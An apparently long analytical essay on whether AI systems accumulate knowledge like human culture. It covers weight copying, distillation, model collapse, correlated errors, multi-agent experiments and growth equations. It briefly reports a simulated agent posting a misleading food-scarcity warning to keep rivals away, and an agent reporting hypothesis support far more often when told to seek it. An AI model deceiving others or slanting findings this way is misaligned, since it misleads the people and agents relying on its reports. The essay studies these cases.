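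Pope's distinction between a fixed head start and a growing one also applies to AI memory. A memory that helps with the first hundred tasks and then stops helping is a fixed head start, like the lessons an ape gets from its mother. To resemble human culture, the benefit would have to keep growing with experience and extend to unfamiliar work. Researchers could check for continued growth by giving an unchanged model more and more experience and seeing whether its performance levels off. The agent that solved 22 more tasks shows that experience can give a head start, but not that it would keep growing.

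Whether continual learning would bring a sudden change depends on how well partial solutions work. Notes already help somewhat, and companies have good reason to adopt each improvement, which favours gradual progress. But purpose-built memory systems still perform worse than simply keeping everything, so nobody seems to have found a good general method. If a single idea solved the problem, developers could apply it to models that were already very capable, and the gain could be rapid. Continual learning is a plausible overhang, but probably a much smaller one than the one culture released, because AI systems already start with so much of what people know.

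### Does relying on tradition slow AI down?

If human power comes mostly from culture, an AI as clever as one person would be far less capable than humanity, because it would be competing with millions of specialists and their tools, institutions and unwritten habits. Some forecasters take this as a reason to expect a slower takeoff. Bakshi similarly draws on Henrich's view that intelligence belongs to a "collective brain" rather than to separate minds. This is a good argument against expecting one new system with human-level reasoning to transform the world by itself, but it is less convincing for a system trained on much of what people have written.

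Other forecasters expect people's dependence on tradition to speed up AI progress. People follow many practices without knowing why, and some of those practices are useless. An AI that could tell which ones worked would keep only those and soon overtake the people it had learned from.

A useful tradition can look like a mistake. Women in Fiji give conflicting reasons for their seafood taboos, and an AI that judged the taboos by those reasons might reject them all. To find out that the taboos protect people, it would need evidence about toxins or about the health of mothers and babies.

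In programming, an agent can often delete a step that seems pointless, run the tests and restore the step if something breaks. It could test thousands of inherited habits this way in a day. The tests may not cover everything the step was for, but mistakes usually show up sooner than they would in medicine or farming, where the effects of dropping a practice may take months or years to appear. In those fields, a smarter system could choose better experiments and learn more from existing records, but it would often have to follow the tradition while it waited for results.

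## How does passing on knowledge differ between AI systems and people?

People cannot transfer skills directly. An apprentice weaver has to watch, listen and practise, and ends up with a somewhat different skill from the teacher's. AI developers, by contrast, can copy a model, with everything it has learned, in seconds. They can also train models on other models' output or give agents shared notes and code. These methods pass on less of what a model has learned than exact copying does, but they leave more room for something new.

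### Copying a model's weights

A model's weights hold everything it learned in training, including skills that nobody has put into words. Laboratories copy the weights constantly during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Many copies of the model attempt tasks, other computers adjust the weights using the results of all the attempts, and every copy then receives the new weights.

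Kimi K2, an AI model from Moonshot, has about a trillion weights. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that sending them to the model's working copies took 53 seconds with a standard method and 7.2 seconds with a new one. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a more specialised system that took 1.3 seconds. Moonshot's tool, *Checkpoint Engine*, updates thousands of processors in about 20 seconds.

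The main drawback of transferring weights is that expensive hardware sits idle. In *WeightBridge*, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) found that processors in one production system spent up to 27% of their time waiting for new weights. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system in which each update moves about 260 gigabytes and takes 15 to 18 seconds. The network could deliver the data to each receiving machine in 0.7 seconds, but gathering, converting and loading it take up most of the remaining time.

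Copying a model's weights loses almost nothing, apart from some rounding when the copies run at lower precision. But it doesn't transfer information that is only in an agent's context window or notes, and it works only if the receiving model has the same design. It also overwrites the receiving model's weights, so if two copies had learned different things, copying the first over the second would erase what the second had learned.

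### Training one model on another's output

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". They don't need the teacher's weights, so the two models can have different designs and come from different companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

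What a student model learns depends heavily on what it sees. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested a small model that could solve fewer than 1% of a set of school maths problems. Training on questions and answers raised this to 3.4%, while training on the step-by-step reasoning of three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. An apprentice similarly learns more from watching a weaver than from looking at finished cloth. On a harder set of problems, the reasoning helped much less. The student got 11% right after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on the reasoning.

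In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) warns that a student model can match its teacher's test scores but be worse at other things, such as judging when it is likely to be wrong or handling unusual cases. Wang cites a study of programming models in which attacks designed to fool the models reduced performance by up to 285% more after distillation. Ordinary accuracy tests had missed this weakness.

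A student model doesn't always need a better teacher model, because it can learn from ordinary text at the same time. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that a small teacher made a student slightly worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on, but 1.6% better at predicting other text.

### Sharing notes and code

AI systems can pass on a single piece of knowledge through notes and code, without retraining. Jiang and colleagues asked two copies of Claude Opus 5 to speed up weight transfer in an existing system. One received the finished WeightBridge software and a general guide, and the other had to find its own improvements.

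| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Working time, excluding waits for experiments | 24.5 minutes | 131 minutes |
| Speed-up on the first test model | 19.7 times | 1.42 times |
| Speed-up on the second test model | 8.8 times | None |

Both agents used the same model, so intelligence doesn't explain the difference. The agent without the software even identified the main inefficiency, but decided fixing it would take too much new code and be too risky. There was only one run of each kind. The software was also made for exactly this job, so most shared code will help less.

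A written description of a study's methods can leave out details that its code contains. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 results from a published study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents reproduced the results exactly. With only a description of the methods, they matched about 1% or fewer exactly, although they got the direction and statistical significance right in 69% and 78% of cases. The description omitted four decisions about how to prepare the survey data that appeared only in the code.

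### Retraining on accumulated work

New models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, and rare knowledge can disappear. Suppose 1% of passages mention a fact, and each new model learns only from 100 passages written by the one before. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 mentions it, in which case no later model can learn it. A small population can lose a craft by chance in much the same way.

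*Context Collapse* (2026) describes work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that training indiscriminately on model output caused "irreversible defects" as rare events disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed. Researchers call this model collapse.

Later work found that collapse depends largely on whether developers keep the original data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical case if each generation's output completely replaces the real data, but finds that keeping even 1% of the real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise concludes that adding new data to the old, instead of replacing it, can reduce collapse. In the example, a later model could relearn the lost fact from the original passages.

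According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers argue that accumulating data only delays model collapse. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data in a training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of real data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses it when performance on unseen examples falls. A model could improve with every generation and still count as collapsed by the first definition.

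The second of these papers proposes starting each round from the same base model and training it on all the checked data so far. New examples target the current model's weaknesses, and a reliable labeller supplies the answers. Because each round starts afresh, mistakes in one model's weights do not pass directly to the next. But *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that remedies for collapse assume that developers control the whole process, know which model produced the data, or have correct labels. A laboratory may be able to meet such conditions for programs it can test, but not for text from the open web.

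### Ten thousand copies are not ten thousand learners

Henrich's equation gives the change in skill per round of copying as −α + β(0.577 + ln N), where α is the copying loss, β is the copying spread and N is the effective population size. Exact copying makes α and β zero, so skill doesn't change. Agents have to try different things to improve. Copies of one model can do this because they choose words partly at random and may receive different instructions. Nobody has measured α or β for AI agents, but suppose α is 6 and β is 1. Skill then rises only if N is above about 227. With 10,000 independent agents, it rises by 3.79 per round, but if the 10,000 agents make such similar errors that the effective population size is only 100, it falls by 0.82.

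Different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

A standard formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), gives the number of independent votes that N models with average correlation r are equivalent to. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

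Mixing models from different companies only slightly reduces shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to read from 15 models' internal activity whether they accepted various claims. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

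However, these vote counts can't be used directly in Henrich's equation, because a vote depends on what most agents think, while Henrich's population improves through its single best member. One agent can still do better than the rest even if they all share a weakness. If 39% of the variation in results came from factors that affected every agent equally, β would fall from 1 to about 0.78, and 10,000 agents would still gain about 1.6 per round. They would do as badly as 100 independent agents only if about 72% of the variation were shared. Similarity between agents therefore does less harm when they are searching for a good idea than when they are voting on an answer, provided somebody can recognise the good idea.

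### Do AI researchers all have the same ideas?

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas from five agent systems running on five models. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out in meaning than human papers in the same research areas, and they were less spread out in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. They were also closer than later human work to the papers the agents had started from, although the agents were instructed to produce novel ideas.

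Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced an even narrower range of ideas than the others. Ideas from different models overlapped heavily, so adding another model added less variety than one might expect.

In more than 20 runs on one research problem in *ResearchGym* (2026), agents always combined the same two techniques, though they gave their methods different names. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that scoring ideas one at a time cannot detect this repetition, because each of a thousand ideas may look new compared with the literature while most of them resemble one another.

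Alizadeh and colleagues found no such narrowing when agents chose how to analyse data. They ran two agents, Codex and Claude Code, 20 times each on a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. Varying a method may be easier for agents than thinking of a new question, since statisticians have already written down many ways to analyse a survey.

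### When people let AI do the learning

People's use of AI could also reduce the variety of human work. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Henrich's model to compare people who use AI as a complement, for suggestions, with people who use it as a substitute, for most of the work. In its main example, complement users have a 20% smaller copying loss and a 5% smaller spread, while for substitute users both are 50% smaller.

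Applying these reductions to the earlier numbers, with 10,000 people who all use AI in the same way, gives:

| Use of AI | Average shortfall from the person copied | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.42 | +3.79 |
| Complement | 4.25 | +4.50 |
| Substitute | 2.71 | +1.89 |

Substitute users do better than other people who copy the same expert. But substitute users' results vary little, so few of them do much better than the expert, and the next generation has less to gain by copying the best. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, substitute users led at first, but complement users overtook them after 18 generations.

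People who compare themselves with their neighbours would still switch to the substitute, because it gives better results straight away. In the simulation, substitute use took over when the population was fully mixed. When people were divided into three groups and mostly copied the AI habits of their own group, complement use could spread instead, because the groups with more variety had time to pull ahead before substitute users took over.

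These results depend on how much AI reduces variety. If substitute users' copying loss fell by half but their spread fell by only 10%, skill would grow by 5.8 per generation, faster than in any row of the table. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have little direct evidence for the size of these effects. They also leave out the possibility that AI makes each round of learning much faster, which could outweigh a smaller gain per round.

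### Recognising the best result

A large population helps only if learners can tell who is best. With α at 6, β at 1 and 10,000 agents, copying an agent at random would lower average skill by 5.4 per round. Agents that sometimes identified the best result and otherwise chose at random would have to identify it about 59% of the time to avoid losing skill.

In a group of models, at least one often has the right answer, but nobody can tell which. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, so 98.4% probably overstates what the models knew between them.

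Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap on a mix of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. The best of 15 models answered 92.3% correctly, while at least one model was right on 96.7%. Chen tested four programs that tried to predict from the question alone which model would answer correctly, but none was reliably better than always using the best model. A judge who could read the answers might choose better, but couldn't help on questions that every model gets wrong. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems.

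Recognising the best result is much easier when a computer can check it, as with a proof or the speed of a program, than when it depends on interpreting evidence. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Agents that read only the conclusions would have learned something the data did not support.

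### Reasoning and saved versions

AI agents can work out why something fails and choose a change that is likely to help, so they don't have to wait for lucky errors. Henrich allows for this with simple skills. If a typical learner can improve on what they copy, α is negative, and even a single learner makes progress. With α at −0.5 and β at 1, one learner copying one teacher would gain about 1.1 per round. Henrich thinks this is rare for complicated human skills, because people find the easy improvements within a few generations.

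The same could happen with AI. The agent without the WeightBridge software found several improvements by reasoning and testing, but they made only a small difference, and it stopped before trying a larger redesign. A more capable or more persistent agent might have gone further. Where agents can test ideas with few resources, they may be able to keep α negative for longer than people could.

AI agents can also keep the original version of a program, so a failed attempt to improve it doesn't damage what they already had. When a net-maker dies, others have only their own imperfect copies of the skill. With α at 6 and β at 1, 100 independent agents have about a 22% chance per round of producing something better than what they copied. If they keep the original whenever they fail, they improve slowly instead of losing 0.82 per round. The number of independent agents therefore affects how fast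 knowledge in files grows more than whether it survives, as long as the agents can tell real improvements from apparent ones.

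## What do groups of AI agents accumulate that single agents do not?

AI agents can save every version of a file, but they have cumulative culture only if later agents find the earlier work, understand it and get further with it than they would have alone. Researchers have tested this by letting agents inherit one another's work and by comparing teams with single agents.

Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained agents by trial and error on simple tasks, with each generation able to watch the one before. Agents that balanced copying with exploring performed better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. *TerraLingua* mentions another experiment, in which groups of language models innovated most when they were only partly connected, as Derex and Boyd had found with people. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*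 (2024) reported effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents.

### Agents that leave notes for their successors

The simulated world in *TerraLingua*, from March 2026, is a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each run starts with 20 agents that all use the same fairly small language model. An agent lives for at most 100 steps and dies sooner if it runs out of energy, which it gets from food. It can give energy to a neighbour, steal some, or spend some on producing offspring with a slightly different personality. At each step it sees only the squares around it, messages from nearby agents, and a short note it wrote to itself in the previous step. Its weights never change, so whatever it learns is lost when it dies unless it has told another agent or written it down.

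Agents can leave texts on the grid, and any agent that reaches the square can read, rewrite, take or destroy them. Most texts were greetings or lists of food, but some developed from a long series of earlier texts. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to rules for sharing energy, and eventually to a master plan that also drew on other agents' food maps. Elsewhere agents wrote a "collaboration wiki", and manifestos for and against central command. One agent posted a misleading warning that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows it hoped to keep the others away.

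Claude models judged how novel each text was and which earlier texts had influenced it. In the main condition, the longest chain of influence averaged 175 links, but only about 0.4% of texts were more than slightly novel.

They then changed the conditions, with five runs of each, lasting up to 3,000 steps:

| Condition | Average length of run (steps) | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main: scarce food, short memory, readable texts | 1,671 | 5.3 |
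| Agents cannot read texts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Agents remember 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents remember 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| No instructions beyond the rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |

Agents that were encouraged to be creative wrote a lot but neglected to eat or reproduce, and most of these populations died out after about one lifetime. When agents couldn't read texts, the chains stayed short, the texts were simpler and groups divided labour less. Removing the agents' personalities left the texts about as complex, while requiring agents to use energy for each text made the texts simpler.

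The populations that could not read texts also lasted longest, which *TerraLingua* suggests is because they had less to think about. Agents in the main condition accumulated texts without getting better at staying alive, unlike a forager who eats better after inheriting a good fishing net. The short chains in the populations that could not read are also weak evidence, because agents can hardly build on texts they cannot see. With plentiful food, the longest chain averaged 102 links instead of 175, but those runs were only a quarter as long.

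The experiment gives little support to *TerraLingua*'s conclusion that scale and intelligence are not enough, because all eight conditions used the same model and the same starting population. A more capable model might have benefited from the longer memory that seemed to confuse this one.

The stricter definition of cumulative culture requires a group to produce something that one agent could not, and the experiment does not show this either. The model had learned about wikis, manifestos and rules for sharing from human writing, and it could probably have written a similar master plan if asked.

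### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Five agents that debate for three rounds call the model 15 times. If they outperform one agent that answers once, the improvement may come from the debate or from the extra calls. A fairer comparison is to have one model answer several times independently and use its most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies. In one of them, a single answer was right 67% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But taking the most common of the five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's, gave 74.7%, so the debate made the group less accurate than a vote on those first answers.

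Across eight of the studies, teams did no better than rivals of this kind or single agents on a matched budget in 74% of 474 comparisons, and on average they scored about four percentage points lower. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of claims about teams, so these figures do not show how often teams help in general.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If one agent has all the information about a question and writes a summary for another, the summary can leave something out, but it can't contain more information about the answer than the first agent had. Splitting the work could therefore only lose information if both agents were perfect readers. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters and checks material might still do better.

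Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of "thinking" tokens, the pieces of text a model uses to reason before it answers. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a small model on simulated household tasks. A team of a planner, a worker and a critic succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the worker alone, but the team made 1.8 times as many calls.

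According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can help if agents have different information, if something outside the group can check their work, or if they make different mistakes. Having different information is not enough if agents don't share it. In one test, five copies of a small model had to choose the best of four candidates. Every copy saw evidence for the wrong candidate, plus a different part of the evidence for the right one. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. After debating, the group was correct 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five copies mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases.

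### Where adding agents helped

In a broader comparison, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task. They compared one agent with four kinds of team: separate workers, workers with a manager, peers who debate, and a mixture of the last two. The single agent was allowed as many steps as the whole team. The average success rates were roughly:

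| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it means finding the recipe, placing the materials and making the object, in that order. Teams of agents split this work into separate jobs anyway and used up the steps they were allowed on messages, including reports on an inventory that every agent could already see.

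Teams rarely helped much when one agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on only six benchmarks, but the pattern would make sense, since a capable agent leaves less for others to fix. If it holds, the tasks that benefit from teams will change as models improve. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the leading ones, and newer models may be able to do alone some of the tasks where teams helped.

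Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the team from one agent to nine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams of peers peaked at a smaller size, and teams with a manager gained little from growing beyond five agents. The number of conversation turns grew faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so on a fixed budget each agent soon has little left for its own work. Even at the team sizes used in the main comparison, single agents had about three times as many successes per token as teams with a manager.

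### A thousand agents with a deadline

Much larger teams can help if the limit is time rather than computing power. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch without internet access. They had no manager, so each agent read what the others had done, claimed a piece of the work, tested its code and merged it into the shared program. Agents also shared confirmed facts and failed attempts with the whole group.

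On five very hard programs, the rebuilt versions passed 19.3% of tests with one agent, 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. For one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

All the agents used the same model and had nearly identical instructions, but larger groups organised themselves in more elaborate ways. In a group of 32, several agents approved a change. When another agent found a case where it failed, they withdrew their approval until the change's author had fixed it. In a group of 128, two agents agreed on a procedure for testing and merging code, and others adopted it, so the group accumulated ways of working as well as code.

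These gains do not contradict the results from equal budgets, because 128 agents used far more computing power than one. Adding agents was also inefficient. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while one agent had not reached 30% after two hours. The group was at least four times as fast, but it had 128 times as many agents. The last eightfold increase, from 128 agents to 1,024, added only about four percentage points.

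The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from sharing findings. Some of it would have happened if the agents had divided up the program and never read one another's findings. Testing a group that could merge code but not see the posted findings would help to settle this. Testing a single agent with the same total working time as the 128 agents would also help, though it would take 32 days.

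### One strong model or many weaker ones?

The most direct test of whether ability or numbers limit progress would spend the same amount on one strong model and on many weaker ones, but none of these studies does this. Kim and colleagues came closest, by mixing strong and weak models in the same team on the web research tasks. Teams with a manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average when mixed than when all members were strong. Teams of peers scored about two points higher when mixed, mainly because of their stronger members. But the teams did not cost the same, so the results don't show whether the money would have been better spent on more weak agents.

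Whether many attempts by a weak model can outperform one attempt by a strong model at the same cost probably depends on why the weak model fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model solves half of a set of problems, the weak model succeeds on 5% of attempts, and 20 weak attempts cost as much as one strong attempt. If the weak model has a 5% chance on every problem, 20 attempts at each will solve about 64% of them, compared with the strong model's 50%. If it instead has a 20% chance on a quarter of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 5%, but 20 attempts at each will solve only about 25% of them, and a thousand attempts would hardly improve on that.

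Both calculations assume that someone can recognise a correct solution and that the attempts are independent. If the weak agents could build on one another's partial results, they might solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Zhan and colleagues' agents built on one another's work, but they all used a strong model.

### The search with 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Its function was still unknown in early October. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports a dispute over how original the finding was. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He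 did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told the New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

Even if the finding was entirely original, it would not show whether the number of agents or their ability mattered more. The agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, which would take one agent more than two years. They may have mainly searched different parts of the databases, in which case using many agents saved time but none needed to learn from another. One agent may have noticed something odd that others built on. Or an earlier model might have missed the pattern however many copies had looked for it. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would have to repeat the search with a weaker model,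 with fewer agents and more time, and with agents that could not see one another's results. It would also need to control how much guidance people gave, because a hint about where to look could matter more than several hundred agents.

### Does intelligence grow socially?

Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city" instead of as a single mind. They imagine an agent that splits into copies when it meets a hard problem, gives each copy part of the work and then recombines the results. They think designers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with fixed roles like judge and jury in a courtroom, as into the agents themselves. Their essay contains no new experiment, so its claims have to be judged by other people's results.

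Those results support the view that organisation matters. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of the same models did much better or much worse than a single agent, depending on the task and the kind of team. In theory, the number of agents could also matter a great deal. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which collaboration creates a threshold size above which a population of agents grows and below which it shrinks, even though each agent's ability stays the same.

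The results give less support to the idea that social organisation matters more than better individual models. More capable models did better across all of Kim and colleagues' designs, and the best-organised team still failed at Minecraft tasks that a single agent could do. The debate that Evans and colleagues describe inside reasoning models also doesn't carry over easily to groups, because each side of a debate inside one model can draw on everything the other has considered, while separate agents have only each other's messages. When separate agents all have the same evidence, they often do better by voting without discussion.

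Part of the thesis is also hard to test. Evans and colleagues regard a language model as a new form of social intelligence because it learned from what people wrote to one another. On that view, even a model that made every discovery alone would count as a social achievement.

A narrower version of the claim could be tested. If groups of agents accumulate knowledge as human societies do, a group's lead over a single agent with the same model and total budget should grow the longer both work. *TerraLingua* followed its agents through many generations but gave them no problem on which to measure progress. Zhan and colleagues measured progress, but only for six hours, and their larger groups had larger budgets. An experiment that measured progress over many generations would have to run for weeks, on problems that keep getting harder, so that a single agent could not catch up once the group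 had finished the easy parts.

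## Would more or better AI researchers keep progress accelerating?

A group of AI agents that makes good progress for six hours may still run out of easy discoveries within a week. Economists have long studied the same problem in human research, and many use a version of the same equation, which relates the rate of discovery to how much research people do and how much they already know. Applied to AI, the equation gives a condition for whether progress would keep accelerating or gradually slow down when AI systems improve their successors.

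### The equation

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as many because some of them try the same things. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means they help on balance, as a better microscope does, while a negative φ means they mostly use up the easy ideas. If both exponents are 1, effort and knowledge multiply, as intelligence and knowledge did in the c × I × K model.

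If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate of knowledge keeps falling when the number of researchers is fixed. Steady growth requires research effort to keep rising. If effort rises by n% a year, the growth rate of knowledge settles at about n × λ/(1 − φ) percent. For example, if λ and φ are both 0.6, increasing research effort by 4% a year sustains 6% growth, but if φ is 0.2 instead, the same increase sustains only 3%.

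### More people, more inventors

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has some chance of being lucky or clever enough to invent something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. A larger population should then improve its technology faster, and better technology feeds more people. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger studied the same feedback, but in Kremer's model the rate of invention depends on population. Population growth should therefore have sped up as population rose.

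Estimates of world population fit this prediction for most of history. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. In 1960 three engineers extrapolated the trend and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The trend broke down decades before that date, as birth rates fell.

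The oldest population figures are rough. Technology might also have sped up by itself, regardless of population, but Kremer calculates that φ would then have to be about 4 to fit the data. At that value, the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have multiplied its growth rate by eight, which did not happen.

Kremer also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the sea rose at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more inventions, the largest regions should have been ahead when Europeans reached the Americas:

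| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Kremer ranks their technology in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. But larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and the Tasmanian evidence is disputed. The comparison is better evidence that isolation holds technology back than for any particular value of λ or φ.

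### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Many growth models of the early 1990s set φ at 1, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. The economist Charles Jones (1995) showed that this prediction did not fit the record of industrialised countries. In his modified model, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows instead of how large it is.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this more directly. For a range of industries, products and firms, it treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth per researcher. The number of researchers had risen substantially while their productivity had fallen sharply. For example, chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips about every two years.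 Bloom and colleagues conclude that growth stayed steady only because the number of researchers rose so much.

*Should-Read*, Equitable Growth's commentary on their paper, questions whether a percentage gain is the right benchmark. Twenty doublings make a chip about a million times as dense, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each one adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors to a chip as before. Percentages are the right measure of whether growth is accelerating, but they don't show that researchers are achieving less in every sense.

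In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) suggests one reason productivity might fall. As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but either way each can invent less alone, so they depend more on teams.

AI systems might largely escape this burden, because a single training run gives the same knowledge to every copy of a model. That would mean a higher φ in the equation. But a laboratory would have to pay for longer training as knowledge grew, and agents could still miss a relevant result if they had too many to search through.

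### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c × A^(λ + φ)

Here c is a constant. Growth accelerates without limit if λ + φ is above 1, stays at a constant percentage if it is exactly 1, and slows in percentage terms if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

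| | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 0.57 years | 1.7 years |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 3.5 years |
| Time for all ten | 5.8 years | 20 years |

When the exponents add up to 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years if nothing slowed them down. When they add up to 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so there is no explosion, although AI still adds more each year in absolute terms.

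Another way to write the condition for acceleration is λ/(1 − φ) > 1. Researchers often call this ratio the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles each time research effort doubles. The ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. It is easier to estimate than λ and φ separately, because one can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort.

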